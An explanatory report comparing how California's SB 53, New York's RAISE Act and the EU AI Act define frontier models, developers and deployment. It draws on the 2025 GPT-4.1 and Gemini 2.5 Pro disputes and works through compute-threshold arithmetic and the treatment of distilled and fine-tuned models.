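# How California, New York and the EU define frontier models, frontier developers and deployment, and whether the definitions resist narrowing

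## What voluntary commitments left undefined, and the three laws that followed

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write prose, produce computer code and answer scientific questions without a separate system for each. California has enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York has enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The European Union's rules form one chapter of the EU AI Act, a much wider law that also regulates the use of AI in areas such as hiring and policing. Each of the three covers only some models and developers, and its definitions determine which companies have duties, for which models, and from what moment.

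A trigger is a condition in a law or commitment that must hold before a duty applies. For example, a law might require a frontier developer to publish a safety report when it deploys a frontier model. That duty has three triggers: the company must be a frontier developer, the model must be a frontier model, and the event must be a deployment. If any of these conditions isn't met, the company owes no report, however risky the model may be. Narrowing means reading or rewriting a trigger so that it covers fewer models, companies or releases. The term is neutral and applies both to a legislature that exempts small university laboratories and to a company that calls a public launch an experiment.

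Before any of these laws applied, the leading developers had promised governments much of what the laws now require. Like the laws, those promises took effect only under certain conditions, and in 2025 companies and their critics disagreed about what the conditions meant.

### How the commitments worded their triggers

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect the models from theft, and publish reports on the models' capabilities and safety evaluation results. Where a commitment mentions particular models, a scope clause limits it to "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause gives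 GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models that a covered model had to surpass.

In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien considered this explicit focus on frontier models one of the announcement's notable features. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, agreed that such models were an important category to regulate, but pointed out within days that the clause excluded systems no more capable than GPT-4.

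The word "current" is a bigger problem because it can be read two ways. If it means the frontier as of July 2023, almost every flagship model released since then is in scope. If it means the frontier on the day a model comes out, the model is in scope only if it beats everything already on the market. Under that reading, the second-best model is exempt even if it is far stronger than GPT-4, and a company can drop out of scope because a competitor launched a week earlier. The clause also has no measure for "overall", so it is unclear whether a model that is ahead in programming but behind in mathematics is covered. The promise to publish reports covers only "new significant model public releases within scope", which adds two conditions, "significant" and "public", without defining either.

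Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of an AI summit in Seoul. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* includes all seven companies that signed in 2023, along with firms from China, South Korea, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, gives the full wording in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments define "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can perform many different kinds of task and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models.

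This is broader than the American wording because it includes models that only match the leading ones. But it still ranks models against each other, and the text gives no date for the comparison and no test for deciding whether one model matches another.

The commitments do not define "deploy", though several of the promises depend on it. In Paragraph I, companies promise to assess risks at several stages, including before they deploy a model, and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In Paragraph IV, they promise not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot bring below their own thresholds. Paragraph VII commits them to public transparency about how they carry out these promises, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. Paragraph VIII commits them to explaining "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in assessing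 their models. Neither Paragraph VII nor Paragraph VIII sets a deadline. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches later, as long as they explained the changes publicly.

### GPT-4.1: "not a frontier model"

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, at first only through its API, which lets software developers build the model into their own products. It published no system card, a report on how a developer tested a model and what it found (Google calls this a model card). A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would therefore not get its own card (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

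OpenAI's fuller explanation compared GPT-4.1 with its other models. Its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer, did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a May post by Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (kinds of input or output, such as sound) or ways of interacting with the model, and was not more intelligent than o3. He wrote that the safety considerations were "substantial" but different from those for frontier models.

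The claim that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model is consistent with the White House text, at least if the frontier moves as new models appear. A model that is less capable than its own maker's other models is not more powerful than the industry frontier. If the frontier is that of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was almost certainly in scope, since OpenAI was selling it as an improvement on GPT-4o, itself a successor to GPT-4. The Seoul wording can be read either way. Oddly, on the day GPT-4.1 came out, the public could not yet use o3 and o4-mini, the two models that supposedly put it behind the frontier. OpenAI released them, with a safety report, on 16 April.

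Critics were concerned less with how GPT-4.1 ranked than with the risks it might pose. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time, and eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) gives a gain of 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. GPT-4o's safety evaluation had found some risks, which OpenAI judged to be below the level at which it would withhold a model. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) observes that without a report on GPT-4.1, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the stronger model had crossed that level. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, told TechCrunch that the improvements made a safety report all the more necessary.

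OpenAI published some figures a month later, when it opened a public web page of safety results on the day it brought GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. The model scored 0.96 against human-written jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. eWeek noted that o3 resisted better on that test. One score on one test is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model below the frontier in capability can still be easier to misuse than a more capable one.

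Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said in April that the norms were voluntary, so each company decided whether and when to publish a card.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: "experimental"

In Google's case, by contrast, nobody doubted that the model was at the frontier. Google called Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental its most advanced model for complex tasks in its launch post of 25 March 2025, *Gemini 2.5*. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that it would almost certainly fall within the White House commitments. Google released it without a model card. Paying subscribers and developers could use it immediately, and free users could four days later, according to 9to5Google.

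A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini told a reporter that there was no card because the company regarded the model as an "experimental" release. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, records the latter exchange.

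A six-page card followed on 16 April, by which time the model carried the label "Preview". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that Google would publish one detailed technical report per model family, and that the report for the 2.5 series would come after the series reached general availability. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Google, unlike its rivals, published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

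Google's release stages did not track what the public could do with the model. 9to5Google reported that the stable version, which Google declared generally available in June, was the same as the 5 June preview. Waiting to publish a full report did have some merit, because Google updated the model in May and early June, and a report on the March version would soon have been out of date. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, suggested that the late and thin model card could mean either that Google had released the model before it finished testing or that it had a new policy of holding results back until every user had the model. He also worried that one report per model family would leave out versions that Google later adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave quite differently from the original model.

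### The parliamentarians' letter

On 29 August 2025, 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories, who later numbered 63, sat in both houses at Westminster and in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments, above all paragraph VIII, because it had refused to tell journalists whether government bodies had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also rejected the label, arguing that a developer has deployed a system once anyone on the internet can use it, and asked Google to define "deployment" that way.

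Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. A spokesperson told TIME that the company's models, Gemini 2.5 among them, went through rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body. The company also said that it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release. Whether the institute received the model before deployment therefore depends on what counts as deployment, which the commitments left undefined. The institute received it after deployment if Google deployed it in March, but may have received it before if Google deployed it in June.

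Even then, a breach is hard to prove. Paragraph I calls for outside evaluations only where "appropriate", and paragraph VIII sets no deadline for a company to explain itself. PauseAI accused Google of violating only "the spirit" of paragraph I, but of explicitly violating paragraph VIII. No one was responsible for ruling on whether a company had breached the commitments. When a member of parliament asked the government in July for its assessment of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the institute was in discussion with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, noted that a longer report on the model had appeared in late June.

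### Four routes of narrowing

These episodes, together with the wording of the commitments, point to four ways in which a company can end up outside a safety duty.

A company can argue that its model is not covered, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. Any trigger that ranks models against each other leaves room for this argument, because all but a few models rank below some other model. A company can also argue that it has not released the model, as Google did while Gemini 2.5 Pro was "experimental". A company that uses a model only internally could make the same argument.

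Neither dispute was about whether the company was covered, because Google and OpenAI had both signed. A voluntary commitment binds only the developers that sign it, whereas a statute has to describe the companies it covers, by their size or by what they have trained. A company can then argue that it does not fit the description.

The last route is to change the definition itself. Under voluntary commitments, the companies largely wrote the definitions. Google decided to publish a detailed report once per model family. In the week GPT-4.1 launched, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is safe to release. It dropped persuasion from the risks it would assess before release, and said it would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Kahn and Nolan found that some experts praised the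 clearer rules while others were alarmed by them. Legislatures and regulators control statutory definitions, but companies can lobby them. New York rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect.

### The three laws

The companies said in 2023 that they intended their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. All three laws now overlap with those commitments, and all rely at least partly on training compute, which the commitments never mentioned.

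Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers written in the computer's version of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total number of operations, not how many are performed per second. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, so developers run many thousands of chips at once. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before releasing it, and the figure does not change when a competitor releases a better model.

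SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act make such a number part of the definition. A model trained with more than 10^26 operations meets the compute test, even if its developer can show that the model is weak. The EU AI Act instead uses a lower number, 10^25, to create a rebuttable presumption. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than that has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models, unless the company proves otherwise.

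California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The state's Legislature found that major developers had voluntarily made publishing safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. A developer must now publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise certain safety concerns. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and send summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally to the Office of Emergency Services. The state's attorney general can enforce the reporting duties by suing for civil penalties.

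New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended act closely follows California's law. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report safety incidents to the state. In New York, they must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. The act also creates an office to oversee these developers within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. As in California, the attorney general has the power to sue.

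The EU AI Act, the oldest of the three laws, entered into force in August 2024, before the disputes over GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must produce some documentation, with partial exemptions for open-source releases. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the European Commission, test the model (including adversarial testing), assess and reduce the risks it poses at Union level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Models already on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

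## What counts as a frontier model: generality and training compute

In California and New York, a frontier model must pass the 10^26 compute threshold and also be general, meaning it can do many different kinds of task. The EU also requires generality, alongside its presumption at 10^25.

### The generality tests

SB 53 makes generality part of its definition of "foundation model". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), which reproduces the statute, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition word for word. Neither law specifies how broad the data must be or how many tasks make a wide range.

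These gaps matter mainly for specialised models, since a chatbot trained on a large part of the internet easily meets all three conditions. A developer only has to show that its model fails one of them. The design condition is probably the easiest to dispute, because it depends on what the developer was trying to build. A company could say that it designed a model only to write software. The adaptability condition is harder to dispute, because it covers whatever people could turn the model into, whether or not the developer intended it.

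The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Act gives no method for measuring this, so in July 2025 the European Commission proposed a rough test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Under this test, a model is probably general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or text-prompted images or video.

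The Commission based the 10^23 FLOP threshold on a passage in the Act's preamble, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. It estimated the compute used to train eight widely used models of roughly that size and got figures from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, points out that the final version raised it tenfold and added the condition about types of output. This narrowing is fairly easy to defend. The Commission explained that several models in its original sample fell below 10^23 FLOP, but that they came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider representative of what the Act should cover.

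The Commission allows exceptions to its test in both directions. One example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP specifically to transcribe speech. It meets the test because it generates text and was trained with ten times the threshold compute, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission reasons the same way about models that only sharpen images or only write songs. A chess or weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the test, because it generates neither language nor pictures. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it is capable of a wide range of tasks. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind developers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

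A coding model would have trouble qualifying for the exception for narrow models. The European Commission counts code as text, so a coding model above 10^23 FLOP meets the rough test. It also treats anything a developer does to a model after the main training run begins as work on the same model, so a company can't train a general model further on code and present the result as a new, narrow one. In a separate Q&A, the Commission adds that a model can still show significant generality after its developer has fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, more focused data set) to be particularly good at one task. This partly addresses Kevin Bankston's worry that Google's documentation would leave out versions of Gemini adapted for coding or cybersecurity.

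California's wording leaves a little more room to argue that a model is too specialised to count. A court would probably treat a model's abilities as evidence of what its developer designed it to do, so a coding assistant that can also summarise a contract and write an essay would be unlikely to be exempt. But a company could still make the argument, because SB 53 has no worked examples like the Commission's.

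Whether the laws cover a science model depends on how it was trained. A language model that receives extra training in chemistry is in much the same position as the coding model. A model trained from scratch on protein sequences, with no ability to use language, falls outside all three laws.

The compute thresholds would currently exclude such models anyway. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for biology, audio and game-playing models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found none that had been publicly disclosed. But a model trained with far less compute can still be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous capabilities in one area while scoring poorly on general tests. The developer of a biology model like that would have no obligations under the frontier rules, and would not need a strained reading of the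 definitions to avoid them.

### Which computation counts

California and New York count "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching some of its arithmetic to whole numbers. For the EU threshold, the Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, however precise the numbers are.

Both state laws count compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. It once took little compute compared with pre-training, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Its share is growing, so a law that counted only pre-training would leave out more and more of the compute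 used to train a model.

In the EU, the compute total covers activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment. The Commission says developers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to those capabilities, and it gives examples of what they can leave out.

| Compute spent on | EU, under the Commission's guidelines | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
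| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Failed synthetic-data experiments whose results the developer discards | Does not count | Not mentioned |
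| Training helper models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and adversarial testing | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the developer needed the other 90 to find the best 10. The Commission does not count the compute for a failed experiment, in which a developer tries a way of generating data, finds that it doesn't work and discards the results, because only what the researchers learned reaches the final model. The guidelines do not cover a training run that a developer abandons halfway, but by the same reasoning its compute would not count unless the developer reused the weights (the parameter values the run produced).

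There is some room for narrowing here. A developer that rejects most of a batch of data must count the whole batch, but one that rejects all of it can call the exercise a failed experiment and count none of it. The state laws do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that generating it happens before "the original training run" and is not part of it.

The guidelines also let a developer estimate compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30%, as long as it documents its assumptions. A developer whose true figure is just over the 10^25 FLOP threshold could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith. Developers must make the estimate before the main training run starts. If it is above the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, and if it is below, they must keep monitoring their compute in case the total rises. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no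 margin of error and do not tell developers how to estimate.

### A worked example

For many language models, the Commission suggests a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

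Suppose that a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^11 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly five times the EU threshold and a little under half of California's and New York's. The developer has to notify the Commission but has not yet trained a frontier model under the state laws.

Counting only active parameters matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The Commission offers its formula for dense models, which use all of them. If the model in the example had 2 × 10^12 total parameters, using that total in the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times too high and above every threshold.

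A developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, each chip's peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached. The Commission's example uses Nvidia H100 chips, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, and assumes they reach 50% of it. At that rate, 20,000 chips would need about eight weeks to perform 4.8 × 10^25 operations.

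Now suppose the developer spends another 6 × 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.08 × 10^26, so the model crosses the state threshold as well. It becomes a frontier model partway through development, without a new pre-training run.

The total is only 8% above the threshold, so the model's status depends on what the developer counts. In reinforcement learning, the model first generates attempts, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the developer then trains it on them, which takes about six. If the developer trains once on everything the model generates, generation uses a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Without it, the total falls to 9.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model is no longer a frontier model. SB 53 counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally includes both steps, and the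 Commission's rule on synthetic data supports that reading. Still, a developer could argue that a model is not being trained while it generates text, and the statute does not expressly rule this out.

### Which models are over the lines

Outsiders rarely have the numbers needed for this calculation. Around mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated at 10^25 FLOP or more, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. Estimates for the 33 ranged from 1.0 × 10^25 for Inflection-2 to 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3. The EU presumption thus extended to models with about 2% of Grok-3's compute, including one from Aramco, the Saudi oil company. The only other model with an estimate above 10^26 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labelled that estimate speculative.

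GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the models at the centre of the 2025 disputes, were both on the list. Epoch believed that each had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but did not know enough to give a number for either. Both would probably have met the EU presumption, even though OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model". Nobody outside the companies could say whether either model would have met California's threshold.

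Even the available estimates of training compute are rough. Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" if it is accurate to within a factor of 3, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 30. For models whose developers disclosed very little, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tested it on models with known compute.

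Estimates of the training compute for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, fall on both sides of California's threshold. Epoch's estimate, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, is below it. A LessWrong post, *How to update if pre-training is dead*, estimated that GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much compute as either of two Chinese models, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each. That works out at 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above the threshold.

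There seem to be no public estimates of training compute for the closed flagship models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and answering users, but only by company, so it can't show whether a particular model is over a threshold. Regulators can ask developers for their figures but may still find them hard to check. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's in-house science service, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared training runs.

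The number of models over each threshold will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. This assumes that the compute of the largest training runs keeps growing 4.6 times a year. If investment stalls, the 2030 figure is 61, and if investment booms and spreads across more companies, it is 528. Epoch counts only new training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one model. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

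These projections estimate how many models will exceed the compute thresholds, but not whether those are the models that most need watching. In 2025 there was reason to doubt that they are. Each earlier GPT model had used more training compute than the one before, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had very likely trained GPT-5, its new flagship, with less than GPT-4.5.

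Epoch's explanation was that reinforcement learning had become a better way to spend money. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in later training. New techniques for training reasoning models then let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now match the result by spending only $20 million on pre-training. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments and data, and its competitors were close behind. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

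Counting reinforcement learning does not solve this problem, because OpenAI cut pre-training compute by much more than it increased reinforcement learning compute. If SB 53 had been in force and its threshold had fallen between the two models, OpenAI would have had to publish a transparency report for GPT-4.5 but not for GPT-5, the better model. Epoch's estimates are too rough to show whether the threshold did fall between them.

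Epoch thought GPT-5 was an exception. It expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because spending on reinforcement learning was growing too fast to remain a small part of the total. Outsiders can't easily confirm that without public estimates for this year's models.

### Is compute a good proxy?

The main argument for using compute is convenience. The Commission accepts that it is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable measure for now. Compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate without much difficulty. Because a company has to reserve chips months ahead, it can tell before training begins whether a model will cross a threshold, whereas it can't test the model's abilities until the model exists. Models trained with more compute also tend to score better on benchmarks.

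A compute threshold also rules out the argument that OpenAI made about GPT-4.1, because it does not rank models against each other. SB 53 lists some qualities of a good definition for the state to use when it reviews the thresholds. Developers should be able to apply the definition early and easily, and outsiders should be able to verify the result. Developers can apply a compute threshold early and easily, but outsiders would struggle to verify the result.

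The most common objection is that training becomes more efficient every year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. At the slow end, the compute needed for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall below the EU's 10^25 threshold in a little over two years, and at the fast end in about seven months. The two Chinese models in the LessWrong post, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, were already well below the EU threshold in 2025, at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP each.

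How much this matters depends on the laws' purpose. If it is to watch the leading models, efficiency gains matter less, because leading developers usually use the compute they save for larger training runs. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, models below the compute threshold will eventually reach that level, and a fixed threshold will miss them. The California legislature acknowledged this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

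A newer objection concerns inference, the computation a model performs each time it answers a question. Reasoning models give better answers when they can work for longer, and a developer can have a model produce many answers and keep the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that such methods can change a model's risks dramatically without additional training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing thresholds and found that none attaches a duty to inference. A developer could therefore stop training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, use a lot of compute for inference, and sell a system as capable as a larger model without having trained a frontier model under SB 53.

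Training thresholds partly account for this, because models mostly learn to use extra thinking time well through reinforcement learning, which all three regimes count. But this doesn't address the compute that the developer adds after release. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds are useful for identifying models that might be highly capable, but are not a way to govern models after training. That seems right, but California and New York give compute a larger role, since a model below their threshold is not a frontier model, whatever it can do. In the EU, the Commission can still designate a model that falls short of 10^25 FLOP.

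Other critics worry more that the definitions will cover too many models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) that the 10^26 threshold has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration first used it in a 2023 executive order, before any model on the market had reached it. A threshold meant for a handful of systems could soon cover a couple of hundred, and the Center calls the burden on developers of relatively harmless models a "compliance tax". That burden is light for small companies in California. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must report serious incidents, but its transparency report needs only seven basic items, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The objection is stronger in the EU, where the compute threshold is ten times lower. A company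 of any size whose model crosses it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and keep the model secure, unless it persuades the Commission that the model doesn't belong in the category.

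## Distilled, fine-tuned and other derived models

Compute is harder to count when a developer makes a model from another model instead of training it from scratch. The new model can keep most of the original's abilities while using a tiny fraction of the compute. If a law counts only the new training, such a model falls far below the threshold, but if it also counts the original's training, it can cover every model derived from one above the threshold, including a version that a hobbyist adapted on a single graphics card.

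### How developers derive one model from another

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Usually the developer collects the teacher's answers to many questions, often with the reasoning written out, and trains the student on them. A developer with full access to the teacher can also train the student to match the teacher's probability for each possible next word. The student can start from scratch or from another existing model.

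Fine-tuning usually adds very little compute. By the Commission's formula, fine-tuning a model of 10^12 parameters on a billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, fine-tuning adds 0.002%.

Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so the model needs less memory and can run on cheaper hardware. Pruning removes parameters or whole layers that contribute little, and developers usually follow it with a short round of training to recover lost performance. Used in moderation, both reduce the cost of running a model much more than they reduce its abilities.

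How much of its teacher's ability a distilled student keeps depends on the student's size and on the task. DeepSeek tested this in the January 2025 paper that introduced its R1 reasoning model. It fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. A student with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1. On graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1%, against 71.5% for R1. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the mathematics problems. When DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter starting model with reinforcement learning instead of distillation, it solved only 47% of them.

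DeepSeek ran these tests on its own models, and they are now old by the standards of the field. Mathematics also suits distillation, since a small model can probably learn a method from worked solutions more easily than a large model's store of facts. Still, the 32-billion-parameter result is enough to make the legal question matter.

### "A preceding foundation model" in SB 53

SB 53's compute count includes later modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site. This wording works well when a company modifies its own model. A fine-tuned version of a frontier model stays above the threshold, and a pruned or quantized version should too, because its remaining parameters came from the original training run.

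Distillation is harder to classify. On a broad reading, the student is a material modification of the teacher, because the teacher existed first and supplied many of the student's abilities, so the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. On a narrow reading, a developer "applies" a modification to a model only by changing that model, and distillation leaves the teacher unchanged. The student is then a new model trained on data from an older one.

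The narrow reading seems stronger. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both adjust the parameters of an existing model, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list, here "other material modifications", as covering only things of the same kind. SB 53 does not define fine-tuning, but California's earlier bill on frontier models, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, also supports this reading. It defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

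But the narrow reading makes an odd distinction. If a developer prunes a frontier model to a tenth of its size and retrains the smaller model on the original's outputs, the original's compute counts, because the smaller model still contains some of the original's parameters. If the developer instead trains a model of the same size from scratch on the same outputs, the original's compute doesn't count, even if the two smaller models perform identically.

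The wording also leaves unclear whose compute counts when one company fine-tunes another's model. If a start-up downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it, one reading is that the original compute counts towards the start-up's version, because SB 53's test is based on the computing power used to train the model and does not limit "the original training run" to a run by the same company. Another is that "the developer" means one company throughout, so the start-up counts only the tiny amount of compute it used for fine-tuning.

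The inheritance reading fits the words better, but it may not matter much to the start-up. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that used 10^21 operations to fine-tune a model has not used 10^26, even if the original developer did. It could therefore offer a frontier model to the public without being a frontier developer, and would not have to publish a transparency report. Nor would the original developer, unless it deployed the modified version itself.

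SB 1047 addressed derived models more directly than SB 53 does. One draft placed duties on developers of a "nonderivative" covered model, so a company could at least look for a rule about derivatives. Under SB 53, a company has to infer the answer from two definitions.

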